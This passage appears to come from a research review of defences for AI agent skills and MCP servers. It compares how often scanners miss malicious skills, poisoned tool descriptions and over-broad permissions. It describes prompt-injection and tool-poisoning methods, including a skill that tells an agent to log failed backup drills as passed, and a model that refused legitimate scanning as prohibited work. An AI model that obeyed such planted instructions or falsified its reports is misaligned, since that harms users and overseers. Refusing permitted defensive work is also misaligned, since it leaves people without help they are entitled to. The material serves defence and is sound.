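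The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance. Their records correctly named the project's repository and its usual release process, according to SLSA (2026), the project that maintains a widely used standard for build security. Checking that the packages came from the expected place would therefore not have caught them. SLSA says that a build system meeting its stricter Level 3 requirements, which keep separate builds from affecting one another, would have prevented this attack. npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. Even Level 3 shows only that the system built the package faithfully from its source, which may itself be malicious.

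Three weeks later, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account to publish malicious versions of at least 32 npm packages. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, noted that these also had valid and accurate provenance. Another compromised package with valid provenance followed in September, as Mascellino reported in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026).

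ClawHub had proposed signing skills but had not started doing so when Koc and colleagues described its process in 2026. A signature could help users avoid an altered copy of a skill they trust. But a signature on File Summariser, the skill that sends a copy of the user's file to an outside address, would only confirm that the instruction to send the file came from the skill's author.

### Harm written as ordinary instructions

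Most package scanners would also find little in File Summariser, because it has no installation script or obfuscated code. Koc and colleagues call the research on malicious packages "necessary context but not a sufficient model" for skills. Xiong and Zhang note that a skill often has little or no executable code to analyse.

Improving a scanner for packages can make it worse for skills. One of the npm scanners, OSSGadget, raised many false alarms because it matched the names of download commands in README files and comments. Ignoring such text would be a sensible fix for packages, but doing the same for skills would make the scanner skip the instructions, which may be harmful.

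Some defences against malicious packages do not transfer to agent skills either. Guo and colleagues recommend that developers consider turning off installation scripts for packages they do not trust, which would stop many of the attacks in their collection. Developers cannot turn off a skill's instructions, because the agent has to read them to use the skill.

The most useful precedent is probably IntelGuard's comparison of a package's behaviour with its stated purpose. ClawScan, ClawHub's reviewing system, makes a similar comparison for skills. But IntelGuard also had more than 8,000 reports about earlier malware to draw on, and its 94% recall was for malicious code, so that figure may not hold for natural-language instructions, such as telling an agent to send a file.

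## How often do scanners miss harmful instructions in skills?

In the most detailed comparison so far, scanners that use only fixed rules missed 15% to 93% of malicious skills, while those that use a language model missed 5% to 31%. Yang and colleagues ran six scanners on the same 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, then examined the scanners' mistakes by hand.

Registries use four of the six scanners: ClawHub's static scanner, Cisco's skill-scanner, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. Independent developers made the other two, which had done well in earlier benchmarks. skillscan-security uses fixed rules. skill-vetter is itself a skill that has a coding agent check another skill against a list of warning signs and judge whether its permissions fit its purpose.

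The researchers ran skill-scanner and SkillSpector both with and without a language model, which made eight modes in all. For the modes that need a model, they repeated the test with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They counted a malicious skill as caught only if the scanner's result was bad enough to block it.

### Where the test skills come from

Registries have yielded few distinct malicious skills, so researchers make most of their test cases themselves. Yang and colleagues drew on seven sets:

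| Test set | Origin of the malicious skills | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalWild | Real skills from public registries | 95 | 34 |
| MalSkillBench, wild part | Real skills from ClawHub repositories | 148 | 19 |
| MalSkillBench, synthetic part | A language model added attacks to harmless skills | 150 | 150 |
| SkillTrustBench | Developers built nine kinds of attack into packages based on real skills | 150 | 150 |
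| SkillBench-1650 | Synthetic | 150 | 150 |
| OASB | Synthetic, with the harm in plain language instead of code | 93 | 68 |
| Skill-Inject | Researchers inserted harmful lines into working skills | 100 | 20 |
| Total | | 886 | 591 |

To make the synthetic skills in *MalSkillBench*, a language model adapted attacks from malicious packages and collections of prompt injections. A coding agent then used each candidate skill in an isolated environment, and the skill entered the set only if the harmful behaviour occurred. Of the candidates with malicious code, 94.5% passed this check, compared with 75.8% of those with prompt injections. Malicious code leaves traces such as new files and network connections, but a prompt injection may leave none, so a second model judged whether the agent had followed it.

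*Skill-Inject* (2026) combines 23 skills with 30 instructions that an agent should never follow and 41 whose danger depends on the context.

### Results with and without a language model

The ranges below cover the three models.

| Scanner | Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static scanner | Fixed rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skill-scanner | Fixed rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
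| SkillSpector | Fixed rules | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| skillscan-security | Fixed rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner | Rules and a model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| SkillSpector | Rules and a model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Model acting as an agent | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
| skill-vetter | Model acting as an agent | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

ClawHub's rules never blocked a harmless skill, but they caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones. Sixty-one of those came from the wild part of MalSkillBench. The rules caught nothing in four of the seven sets.

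This 7.4% is not the recall of ClawHub's badge, because the final verdict comes from ClawScan, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

skillscan-security shows that fixed rules can reach high recall, at the price of flagging half of all harmless skills. A language model gave skill-scanner similar or better recall with far fewer false alarms. Its false-positive rate still rose from 12.0% to about 17%, because the model cannot remove findings that came from the rules. SkillSpector's model can. With Qwen3.6 this lowered the scanner's false-positive rate from 17.3% to 7.0%, but GPT-5.4 added more false alarms than it removed and pushed the rate up to 22.2%.

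skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had the best overall balance. It caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. None of the registries in the survey runs it on their listings. The best of the scanners that registries do use was skill-scanner with Qwen3.6, which missed only 4.9% of the malicious skills but flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones.

*MalSkillBench* found a similar gap on its full collection of 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular skills from ClawHub. skill-scanner's recall rose from 35.6% to 92.7% when the researchers switched on a model, but it then flagged 37% of the popular skills. A scanner from the software company Sentry that also combines rules with a model had the highest recall, 98.4%, and flagged 23% of the popular skills.

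The same benchmark covers two services whose inner workings are not public. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the malicious skills and flagged only four of the 4,000 popular ones. Snyk's scanner for agent extensions caught 28.7% and flagged 82 of the popular ones. The Snyk audits on skills.sh may use a different configuration from the one tested.

### Harm in plain language

OASB most closely resembles the File Summariser case. Each skill in OASB is a single SKILL.md file, and the harm comes from the instructions it contains.

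| Scanner | Caught by fixed rules alone | Caught with Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 7 of 93 (7.5%) | 90 of 93 (96.8%) |
| SkillSpector | 11 of 93 (11.8%) | 60 of 93 (64.5%) |

None of these four modes raised a false alarm on the 68 harmless skills in the set. SkillSpector did better with GPT-5.4, catching 92.5%. Rules written for instructions can also find some of this harm. skillscan-security, which looks for known phrases and suspicious combinations of words, caught 50 of the 93.

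Scanners for ordinary code have no such rules. In January 2026 Liu and colleagues reported a comparison of scanners on 100 skills, half of which they had labelled vulnerable. Three established tools for finding security flaws in code, Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk Code, found between 58% and 68% of the vulnerable skills but none of the prompt injections. The researchers' own scanner, SkillScan, which combines rules with language models, found 78.6% of the prompt injections.

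These figures need caution because two of the paper's appendices contradict each other. One gives the results above, while the other states that the researchers did not benchmark SkillScan against such tools and describes only an informal trial on 50 skills. In that trial, Bandit found 62% of the code problems and again none of the prompt injections. The failure to find any prompt injections is believable either way, since these tools analyse program code and cannot interpret the instructions in SKILL.md, but the exact percentages for the code problems are less certain.

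### Flagging a skill for the wrong reason

A scanner can flag a malicious skill without detecting what makes it malicious. For example, it might report a missing permission declaration but miss an instruction to leak a file. Most tests count this as a success.

In *SKILLSECURER*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on 345 skills with a known harmful insertion, 165 of them from Skill-Inject. For each scanner, they recorded separately whether it reported any finding and whether at least one finding concerned the insertion. For the competing scanners, GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, judged whether a finding concerned the insertion. The figures below cover only the 165 skills from Skill-Inject. The lower end of each range counts only clear matches, and the upper end adds plausible ones.

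| Scanner | Any finding | Finding about the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner, rules only | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 80.0% | 29.7–31.5% |
| skill-scanner with Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 78.8–79.4% |
| SkillSpector with Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard with Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.8% | 47.3–85.5% |
| SkillSecurer with Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% |

SkillSpector's apparent success on this kind of attack falls as the standard for detection becomes stricter. With rules alone, it flagged something in about 80% of skills, but it found the attack itself in only about 30%. Yang and colleagues, who required a blocking result, measured a recall of 15% for the same rules on their own 100 cases from Skill-Inject.

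A user who reads the findings behind a badge and sees only a complaint about a missing declaration may reasonably decide that the omission is harmless and install the skill.

SkillSecurer, the researchers' own scanner, also found every insertion in the other 180 skills. Its design is simpler than its competitors', with no separate detectors for each type of threat. It asks the model to consider the whole skill and its intended workflow, and to quote the text behind each finding. It then discards any quotation that does not appear in the files.

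A perfect score partly reflects how the researchers set up the test. They chose Claude Sonnet 5 because it had scored best on the same Skill-Inject cases. They built the other 180 skills by having DeepSeek V4 Pro add attacks to 20 harmless skills, which they picked from those in which SkillSecurer had found nothing. SkillSecurer also flagged 45 of 130 skills that another benchmark had labelled normal. Human reviewers agreed with 74 of its 87 findings in those skills, but considered them weaknesses rather than deliberate attacks.

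Some of the 180 generated attacks involve no data theft or dangerous command. In one, a skill for testing backups instructs the agent to record failed recovery drills as passed. An organisation that used the skill would not discover that its backups didn't work until it needed them. Without a model, skill-scanner detected 2.2% of the generated attacks and SkillSpector detected about 25%.

### Why scanners miss harmful skills

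The two types of scanner fail at different points. Yang and colleagues traced each missed skill to its cause, counting the skill once for each scanner and model that missed it. The figures here exclude labelling errors and files that a scanner could not read.

| What happened | Fixed rules | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner did not find the harmful part | 1,602 (84%) | 263 (22%) |
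| The scanner found it but did not block the skill | 310 (16%) | 934 (78%) |

Scanners with fixed rules most often missed harmful instructions because no rule matched, which accounted for 1,120 misses. For example, one weather skill quietly gave an outsider lasting access to the user's computer. SkillSpector had a rule for this, but skill-scanner did not. Another 482 misses involved instructions in ordinary language. One skill, advertised as a way to recover lost Bitcoin, included an instruction for the user to download and run a program first, but it contained no command that a rule could recognise.

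In the remaining 310 cases, the rules detected the harmful behaviour but rated it too low. For example, skillscan-security detected one skill uploading customer data but reported it as undeclared network access of medium severity. Raising the severity of that warning would also block many harmless skills, because it appeared in 29.3% of them, compared with 48.3% of malicious ones.

A language model usually understands a harmful instruction, but the scanner can still misjudge how serious it is. In 151 of the 177 cases that skill-vetter failed to block, it had recognised the attack. It let 92 of those through because the folder contained no code that would carry out the attack. By that reasoning, File Summariser would pass too. In another 20 cases, skill-vetter treated manipulation of the agent's answers as a quality issue. In 19, it advised the user to remove the dangerous part before installing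 but did not block the skill.

AI-Infra-Guard dismissed real findings at its review stage in 324 of its 412 misses:

| Reason for dismissal | Misses |
|---|---|
| Outside the scanner's scope | 120 |
| No code to carry out the attack | 90 |
| No direct harm | 65 |
| No reason given | 29 |
| Legitimate behaviour | 20 |

The scanner detected a prompt injection in one of the 20 skills in the last row, but dropped the finding because it treated SKILL.md as a source of trusted instructions. This reasoning is circular, since the scanner is supposed to determine whether that file can be trusted.

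SkillSpector and skill-scanner more often missed attacks because of how they scored them. Low ratings explain 203 of the 454 attacks SkillSpector missed when it ran with a model, and 119 of the 200 that skill-scanner missed. In another 109 cases, SkillSpector's rules alone would have blocked the skill, but the model's review removed the findings that would have led to the block. skill-scanner failed to find the attack in 66 cases, and in 39 of these the model never received the skill's instructions.

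### Better prompts and better evidence

If a scanner already recognises most attacks, changing how it weighs them should help. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding to skill-vetter's instructions. They instructed the model not to excuse an attack because it came without code, caused no immediate damage or affected only the quality of an answer. They also listed things that are not attacks in themselves, such as logging in to a service or having an ordinary security flaw.

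The original and revised prompts were each run three times with each model on 600 new skills from MalSkillBench and SkillTrustBench. The biggest improvement was with GPT-5.4 on the 300 MalSkillBench skills, where the revised prompt reduced average missed attacks from 10.7 to 6.3 out of 150 and average false alarms from 66.3 to 8.7. False alarms fell with every model on both benchmarks. Missed attacks fell in four of the six combinations of model and benchmark and rose slightly in the other two.

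The researchers then tested both versions on SkillSafetyBench, a set of 154 malicious and 112 harmless skills that they had not used to diagnose the failures. The average recall below is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Main test | SkillSafetyBench, original prompt | SkillSafetyBench, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 29% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 92.4% | 33% | 58% |
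| GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 66% | 79% |

The revised prompt helped two of the models considerably, but the table also shows that the main test's results carried over poorly to these attacks. skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, the best combination in the main test, missed about 7 in 10 of them and did slightly worse with the revised prompt.

Other researchers have changed the evidence the model receives. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that checks each suspected problem against the passage it came from before reporting it. This check cut the false-positive rate from 33.5% to 4.6% while leaving recall at 96.0%, so a review stage need not discard real attacks. On a public subset of SkillTrustBench with 556 cases, the scanner reached a recall of 95.9% with a false-positive rate of 4.2%. SkillSieve, a competing scanner, had a lower false-positive rate of 0.6%,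 but its recall was only 55.4%. It uses fixed rules to choose which skills a model will examine, so the model cannot correct what the rules overlook.

Running a skill may provide better evidence than reading it. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested a reviewing model with different kinds of evidence. Given only the skill's contents, the model wrongly flagged 21 of 60 harmless skills. Adding the results of fixed rules reduced this to three, but made the model so reluctant to flag skills that it caught only 35% of the malicious ones. When it instead received a record of what the skill did in a test environment, it caught 79%. With both the rule results and the record, it caught 85% and wrongly flagged five harmless skills.

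### How much depends on the model

A scanner's recall depends heavily on the model it uses. On MalWild, the set of real malicious skills, AI-Infra-Guard caught 72.6% with Qwen3.6, 47.4% with GPT-5.4 and 9.5% with DeepSeek-V4. skill-scanner caught more than 91% with Qwen3.6 or DeepSeek-V4 and 38.9% with GPT-5.4. SkillSpector did best on the same set with GPT-5.4, so no model was best for every scanner.

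Adding a model to review a scanner's findings can lower recall. SkillSpector caught 95.8% of the malicious skills in MalWild using its rules alone, but 48.4% when Qwen3.6 reviewed the findings.

Mecca and colleagues found smaller differences when they replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. The share of generated attacks identified fell from 100% to 91.7% for SkillSecurer and from 99.4% to 75.0% for SkillSpector. They also tried Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, but it aborted every run because its safeguards blocked the scan as prohibited cybersecurity work.

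Small models can be poor at telling attacks from ordinary behaviour. *The Devil Wears Markdown* tested skill-scanner with an eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which is small enough to run on a personal computer. The scanner caught 85% of malicious skills but also flagged 40 of the 60 harmless ones.

Cost does not predict accuracy either. According to Yang and colleagues, skill-vetter cost about a tenth of a cent per skill with Qwen3.6 and 51 cents with GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4, it also flagged nearly five times as many harmless skills. Scanning a registry the size of ClawHub once, with about 65,000 listings, would cost roughly $75 with Qwen3.6 and $33,000 with GPT-5.4.

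The same scanner and model can also disagree with themselves. Yang and colleagues ran the scanners three times with Qwen3.6 and identical settings, and counted the skills in MalWild whose verdict changed at least once:

| Scanner | Skills with changing verdicts |
|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 16.3% |
| skill-vetter | 33.3% |
| SkillSpector | 57.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 64.3% |

Overall accuracy barely changed between runs in most tests, because skills that switched from pass to block roughly offset those that switched the other way. People choosing a scanner therefore can't tell from average accuracy how often its verdicts on individual skills change. A skill's badge may depend on which run the registry published. MalWild is an especially hard set because other researchers had once labeled all its harmless skills malicious. On OASB, the verdicts of skill-scanner and skill-vetter changed for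 fewer than 3% of skills.

### How much depends on the test set

Malicious skills found in the wild are too alike to test scanners fairly on their own. *MalSkillBench* found that VirusTotal's recall was 66 percentage points higher on the benchmark's wild skills than on its full collection, which moved VirusTotal from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. Two accounts had published 81% of those wild skills, and antivirus engines are good at recognising repeated malware.

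The wild skills also contain little of the harm specific to agents, with only 12 of the 703 trying to change the agent's goals, identity or rules. Nearly all the evidence on how well scanners detect such attacks therefore comes from examples researchers made. Scanners in Yang and colleagues' comparison tended to score higher on synthetic sets than on wild ones, probably because each synthetic set repeats a limited number of patterns that stand out from its harmless skills. Real attacks in plain language may therefore be harder to detect than the OASB results suggest.

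Merging many collections of skills helps only to a limited extent. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, combined 13 public sources into a benchmark of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. They found 34 skills that one source labelled malicious and another harmless. They then trained simple text classifiers on some sources and tested them on others. The best classifier wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless skills when the training and test skills came from the same sources, but 62.4% when the test skills came from new sources. It still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills in the new sources, largely because it tended to flag unfamiliar skills as malicious.

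Wang and colleagues also ran three scanners without a language model on the new sources. SkillSpector caught none of the 839 malicious skills, and skill-scanner caught 2.5%. SkillFortify, an academic scanner, caught 25.3% but flagged half of the harmless skills. One of the sources was SkillFortify's own benchmark, and SkillFortify did worse when that source was excluded. These rates are much lower than those in Yang and colleagues' test, where the same rules in SkillSpector caught 52.0%, partly because Wang and colleagues gave the scanners only the main text of each skill, without its scripts. Their test is therefore a poor measure of a whole scanner but a fair indication of how little fixed rules can detect from instructions alone.

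Labels cause smaller errors. Among the missed attacks, Yang and colleagues found six skills with no identifiable attack, four of them in OASB.

All these test sets are fixed, so they do not measure how often scanners miss skills whose authors adapt to the scanner. They also consist mainly of deliberate attacks. Gandhi and colleagues point out that a high score on them is therefore little evidence that a scanner catches weaknesses in honestly written skills, such as an instruction to act on whatever a web page says. Their scanner reported 59 such problems in 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, and human analysts confirmed 53.

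## How often do scanners miss malicious tool descriptions and servers?

A skill is a folder of files, so a scanner can usually read all of it. An MCP server is a program, and some of the best-known MCP scanners read little more than the list of tools the server provides. In two tests from 2026, fixed rules applied to this list caught 16% and 21% of attacks.

### What a scanner can inspect

Suppose an attacker publishes a calculator server that steals the user's private notes. The attacker could put instructions in the tool description that make the model hand over the notes. The description could also be harmless while the calculator's code searches the disk for the notes. Or the server could offer a harmless description at first and replace it with a malicious one after the user connects.

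A scanner's chance of catching each version depends on what it inspects:

| What the scanner inspects | What it can find | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The advertised tool list | Harmful instructions in tool names, descriptions and input specifications | The code, the launch settings and the results that tools return |
| The source code | Harmful code, and descriptions written into the code | Servers without public code, and differences between the published code and the program that runs |
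| The running server | What the server does during the test, including changes to its tool list | Anything that does not happen during the test |

Source code is often unavailable. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the records of all 21,643 servers in the official public MCP registry in August 2026 but could obtain code for only 66% of them.

Getting the tool list can also be difficult, because the scanner first has to start the server or connect to it. Zhao and colleagues point out that the scanner mcp-scan launches the server, so any harmful startup code runs before the scan finishes. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, had to supply login credentials and supporting services before they could use mcp-scan. They tried it on 83 servers and scanned 73 successfully, some only after the scanner's developers fixed a fault.

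A scanner that requests a server's tool list only once cannot detect changes to the tool descriptions. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes a test that requests a running server's tool list twice, with a pause or a tool call in between, and compares the results. This can detect a change within one session, but not one the server makes a week later.

### A test on 120 generated servers

In September 2025 Zhao and colleagues reported a test of two scanners on 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. They generated the servers by combining a small stock of harmful and harmless parts, so many servers share parts. For example, the stock contained only five malicious launch commands.

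One scanner, mcp-scan from Invariant Labs, analyses tool descriptions and how data could flow between tools. The other, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, used OpenAI's GPT-4o in this test to inspect each server's code and configuration. ClawHub now uses AI-Infra-Guard for skills. The researchers did not count a warning about an unrelated problem as a detection.

mcp-scan flagged four of the 120 servers, all of them with poisoned tool descriptions. AI-Infra-Guard did much better overall, but its results varied with the location of the attack. The table shows six of the 12 categories:

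| Location of the attack | Caught by mcp-scan | Caught by AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs at startup | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Launch settings | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Code inside a tool | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Tool description | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Results that a tool returns | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The server's own name and description | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The overall figure of four in 120 slightly understates mcp-scan's performance, because it is not designed to inspect most of these places. Its result for tool descriptions is more informative, since they are its main subject and it still missed six of ten. AI-Infra-Guard also missed six, even though it used a language model. It recognised harmful code well but was poor at spotting misleading text.

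The test included no harmless servers, so it could not measure false-positive rates. Zhao and colleagues do not state which scanner versions they used, and GPT-4o is now an old model. With newer models, AI-Infra-Guard caught 80% to 88% of malicious skills in the autumn 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues. However, tool descriptions are a different kind of text from skills, and the later MCP server tests described below did not include AI-Infra-Guard.

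Cost was another obstacle in 2025. Each AI-Infra-Guard scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50, so scanning every server in the official registry once would cost nearly $11,000.

A poisoned description that a scanner misses may cause harm in some applications but not in others. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues connected a server with a poisoned description to several applications. With GPT-4o, the attack worked in all 15 trials in a simple agent program and in none of the 15 in Cursor, a code editor. When they gave the simple program Cursor's standing instructions to the model, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%.

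### Fixed rules and known phrases

Cisco's open-source mcp-scanner comes with fixed rules for checking tool descriptions. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) tested the unmodified rules on 142 descriptions. The 48 malicious descriptions came from *MCPTox*, the benchmark for tool poisoning, and the 94 harmless ones came from popular servers, including some by Amazon and Microsoft. The rules caught 10 of the malicious descriptions (20.8%) and flagged 6 of the harmless ones (6.4%).

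Mattsson and colleagues also trained three text classifiers, and each classified all 142 descriptions correctly. They would probably do worse in a registry, because every malicious description, in training and in testing, came from the same benchmark. One classifier also treated instruction-like wording as a sign of malice, though a legitimate description may need to give the model instructions too. Similar classifiers for skills raised far more false alarms when Wang and colleagues tested them on unfamiliar sources.

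In a larger test published in September 2026, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues altered 31 real MCP servers to imitate packages that an attacker had taken over. They then recorded an agent using the servers in isolated containers. For comparison, they ran version 4.8.1 of Cisco's scanner offline on the tool lists, with all ten of its rule sets and no language model.

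The scanner flagged 116 of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect, a recall of 15.9%. It flagged 16.3% of the 1,140 other sessions, so its warnings did not distinguish successful attacks from other sessions.

The false-positive rate could be lower for servers that nobody had altered, because in some of the other sessions the server had been altered but the agent never triggered the attack. If the scanner flagged a poisoned description in such a session, the test counted a correct warning as a false alarm.

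King and colleagues say recall is low because the rules look for particular phrases, mostly from published examples of tool poisoning, while many of the poisoned descriptions put the same kind of pressure on the model in different words. Better rules or a language model could correct this.

The other reason, which is harder to fix, is that 52 of the 82 malicious variants changed only what the server did and left its tool list unchanged. A scanner that reads only the tool list cannot detect these, whatever method it uses, so it would catch at most 30 of the 82 variants, or 37%.

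The researchers also tried detectors that examined each session after it finished, using the agent's conversation, the tool list and a log of computer operations such as opening files and making network connections. A statistical model trained on other sessions from the collection caught 92.2% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. A general language model, Qwen3-80B, needed only 14 labelled examples to catch 73.2%, with a false-positive rate of 7.3%. It caught 460 of the 615 attacks that Cisco's rules had missed.

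These detectors had an advantage because they could examine an attack that had already happened. To get similar evidence, a registry would have to run each server in a test environment before publishing a badge, and an attack that did not start during the test would leave no evidence.

Monitoring a program while it runs works only if the rules suit that program. King and colleagues also tested the default rules of Falco, a widely used security monitor for Linux computers. Falco flagged every session, harmful or not, because its rules treat actions such as starting a command shell as suspicious, and coding agents routinely do this.

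### Whether a language model closes the gap

These tests used only part of Cisco's product. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences for MCP, describes a scanner that combines the fixed rules with a language model and Cisco's commercial detection service. The difference could be large, judging by Cisco's separate scanner for skills, which caught 36% of malicious skills with rules alone and at least 88% with a model.

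A model would probably also help with reworded tool descriptions, since it does not depend on exact phrases. But neither Mattsson and colleagues nor King and colleagues tested Cisco's MCP scanner with its model switched on. AI-Infra-Guard achieved only 4 in 10 with GPT-4o, so using a model does not guarantee good results, though a current one might do much better. King and colleagues' result for Qwen3-80B does not show how much a model would help with descriptions alone, because that model also had evidence of what the server did.

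Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, did test Cisco's MCP scanner with a model, GPT-5.4, but on a different problem. They compared three tools on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and 130 without:

| Tool | Vulnerable servers missed | Other servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's MCP scanner with GPT-5.4 | 95 (73.1%) | 32 (24.6%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 83 (63.8%) | 56 (43.1%) |
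| VIPER-MCP | 10 (7.7%) | 0 |

The vulnerabilities were unintentional coding mistakes, such as putting a file name supplied by the agent into a system command without checking it. The tool's description can be accurate, because the developer does not know about the mistake.

Cisco's scanner missed most of these vulnerabilities because its model checked the tool descriptions, while the mistakes were in the code. Its 73.1% miss rate therefore doesn't estimate how often it misses tool poisoning, where the harmful text is in the description. VIPER-MCP traces how input moves through the code and then tries to exploit the running server. It doesn't look for malicious descriptions, so its low miss rate doesn't apply to tool poisoning either.

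The false alarms are more relevant to badges. According to Sun and colleagues, Cisco's model labelled tools unsafe because their descriptions mentioned powerful functions, even legitimate ones. A model that reads only descriptions may therefore add false alarms as well as detections. But 24.6% is not a general false-positive rate, because two experts had checked that the 130 other servers were free of exploitable flaws of the kinds under study, and some could have had different problems.

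### How common tool poisoning is in public servers

Hasan and colleagues studied 1,899 open-source MCP servers, but mcp-scan, which they used to check for tool poisoning, worked on only 73 of them. It found tool poisoning in four of those 73, which is the source of the frequently repeated figure that 5.5% of MCP servers contain it.

Hasan and colleagues call these cases "potential" tool poisoning in their results section but drop the qualification in the abstract, where they kept the figure when they revised the paper in April 2026. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) repeats the figure as though it applied to all 1,899 servers. The sample had only 73 servers, so given sampling error alone, mcp-scan could plausibly flag anywhere from about 2% to 13% of a larger sample. The share that really contain tool poisoning could be lower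 still, if some of the four warnings were mistaken.

False warnings were common in at least one small test. AppSec Santa's *MCP Server Security Audit 2026* (2026), from an independent website, reports running two scanners on 33 local servers with 433 tools. Pattern rules produced 27 warnings, and the site considered six of them genuine concerns. Most of the other 21 came from rules that treated standard tool descriptions as threats. The site calls this a false-positive rate of 78%, but that figure is the share of warnings that were wrong, so precision was 22%.

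Larger surveys have found far less tool poisoning. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* found only two suspicious descriptions on mcp.so, excluding demonstrations. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers from the official registry, found none, and put the statistical upper limit at 0.027% of servers, or about four.

That limit is too low, partly because the scanner could check only descriptions it extracted from the code. It extracted tool definitions from 4,238 of 13,051 repositories. For those repositories alone, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.09%.

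The calculation also assumes that the scanner would have recognised any poisoned description it read. Kraishan used four patterns for obvious cases and acknowledges that they would miss disguised ones. If these patterns caught only a fifth of poisoned descriptions, as Cisco's rules did in the test by Mattsson and colleagues, the limit would rise to about 0.45%. This is still less than a tenth of the 5.5% figure, but it does not cover servers whose code is not public.

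Together, these surveys suggest that tool poisoning is rare in public servers. They cannot show how rare, because researchers search for it with the same kinds of scanner that miss most of it in tests.

Other weaknesses are much more common. Kraishan's scanner flagged 9.6% of servers for network settings that could let outsiders connect without authentication. When Kraishan checked 42 of these warnings by hand, 30 were correct, which reduces the estimate to 6.8%. Of 42 warnings that a server might let an attacker run commands, only seven were correct, which reduces that estimate from 1.06% to 0.18%. Published rates from different scanners are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers have checked a sample of the warnings by hand.

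## Do scanners notice excessive or growing permissions?

Scanners notice some extensions that have too much power. In one test, six existing tools flagged between 14% and 86% of 100 skills that did more than their users' tasks required. Such extensions may contain nothing false or hidden for a scanner to look for, unlike a poisoned tool description, which contains text that should not be there. Even when a scanner notices the problem, the final badge may not mention it, and a scan of one extension cannot show what it makes possible alongside others.

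### Why the files alone cannot settle it

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that analyses a code repository, collects information about the user's computer and sends its report to an outside address. All three actions are proper if the user asked for them, but the collecting and sending are excessive if the user asked only for a local summary of risky changes, even though the skill's files are the same in both cases.

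The researchers therefore judge each sensitive action, such as reading private data or running a command, against a particular request. An action is excessive if the request does not authorise it or if the agent could complete the task without it. A scanner that reads only the skill's files has no request to compare actions with, so it has to rely on the skill's stated purpose.

An extension's capabilities also depend on the host, the application that contains the agent. The host controls which folders the agent can reach, whether it can run commands and when the user must approve an action. Xiong and Zhang note that the same skill can therefore have different capabilities on different hosts. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* reports that MCP hosts ask the user to confirm each tool call by default but also offer modes that run some or all tools automatically.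 Unlike Android, which enforces permissions in the same way for every app, MCP has no central enforcement system, and *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports that some servers perform no authorisation checks.

The optional field in SKILL.md that lists pre-approved tools does not restrict the skill, although it resembles a set of permissions. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in at least one major agent, the field removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool available. The study covered 6,309 skills from ClawHub and SkillsMP. Of the 6,061 with a readable header, only 770 (12.7%) listed any tools.

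Even those lists were unreliable. About 59% left out something the skill could do, 39% included something it did not need, and some did both. An omission misleads a reviewer but leaves the confirmation prompts in place, while an unnecessary entry gives the skill more freedom. On ClawHub, 88% of the lists left something out, compared with 31% on SkillsMP. The field also has no way to list access to passwords or other credentials.

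### How many skills have powerful capabilities

Xiong and Zhang searched ClawHub's skills for evidence of twelve privileges, including running commands, using the network and reading credentials. Of the 64,324 skills they could read, 85.06% showed evidence of at least one privilege, and 25.25% showed evidence of four or more. Running commands (58.08%) and network access (57.06%) were the most common, and destructive actions were the rarest (1.61%).

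These figures come from matching text and do not prove that a skill uses the privilege. Nearly all the matches came from hand-written patterns for things such as a web address or a block of shell commands, so a skill might count as having network access only because it links to its documentation. The researchers had not yet checked the patterns against independently labelled skills.

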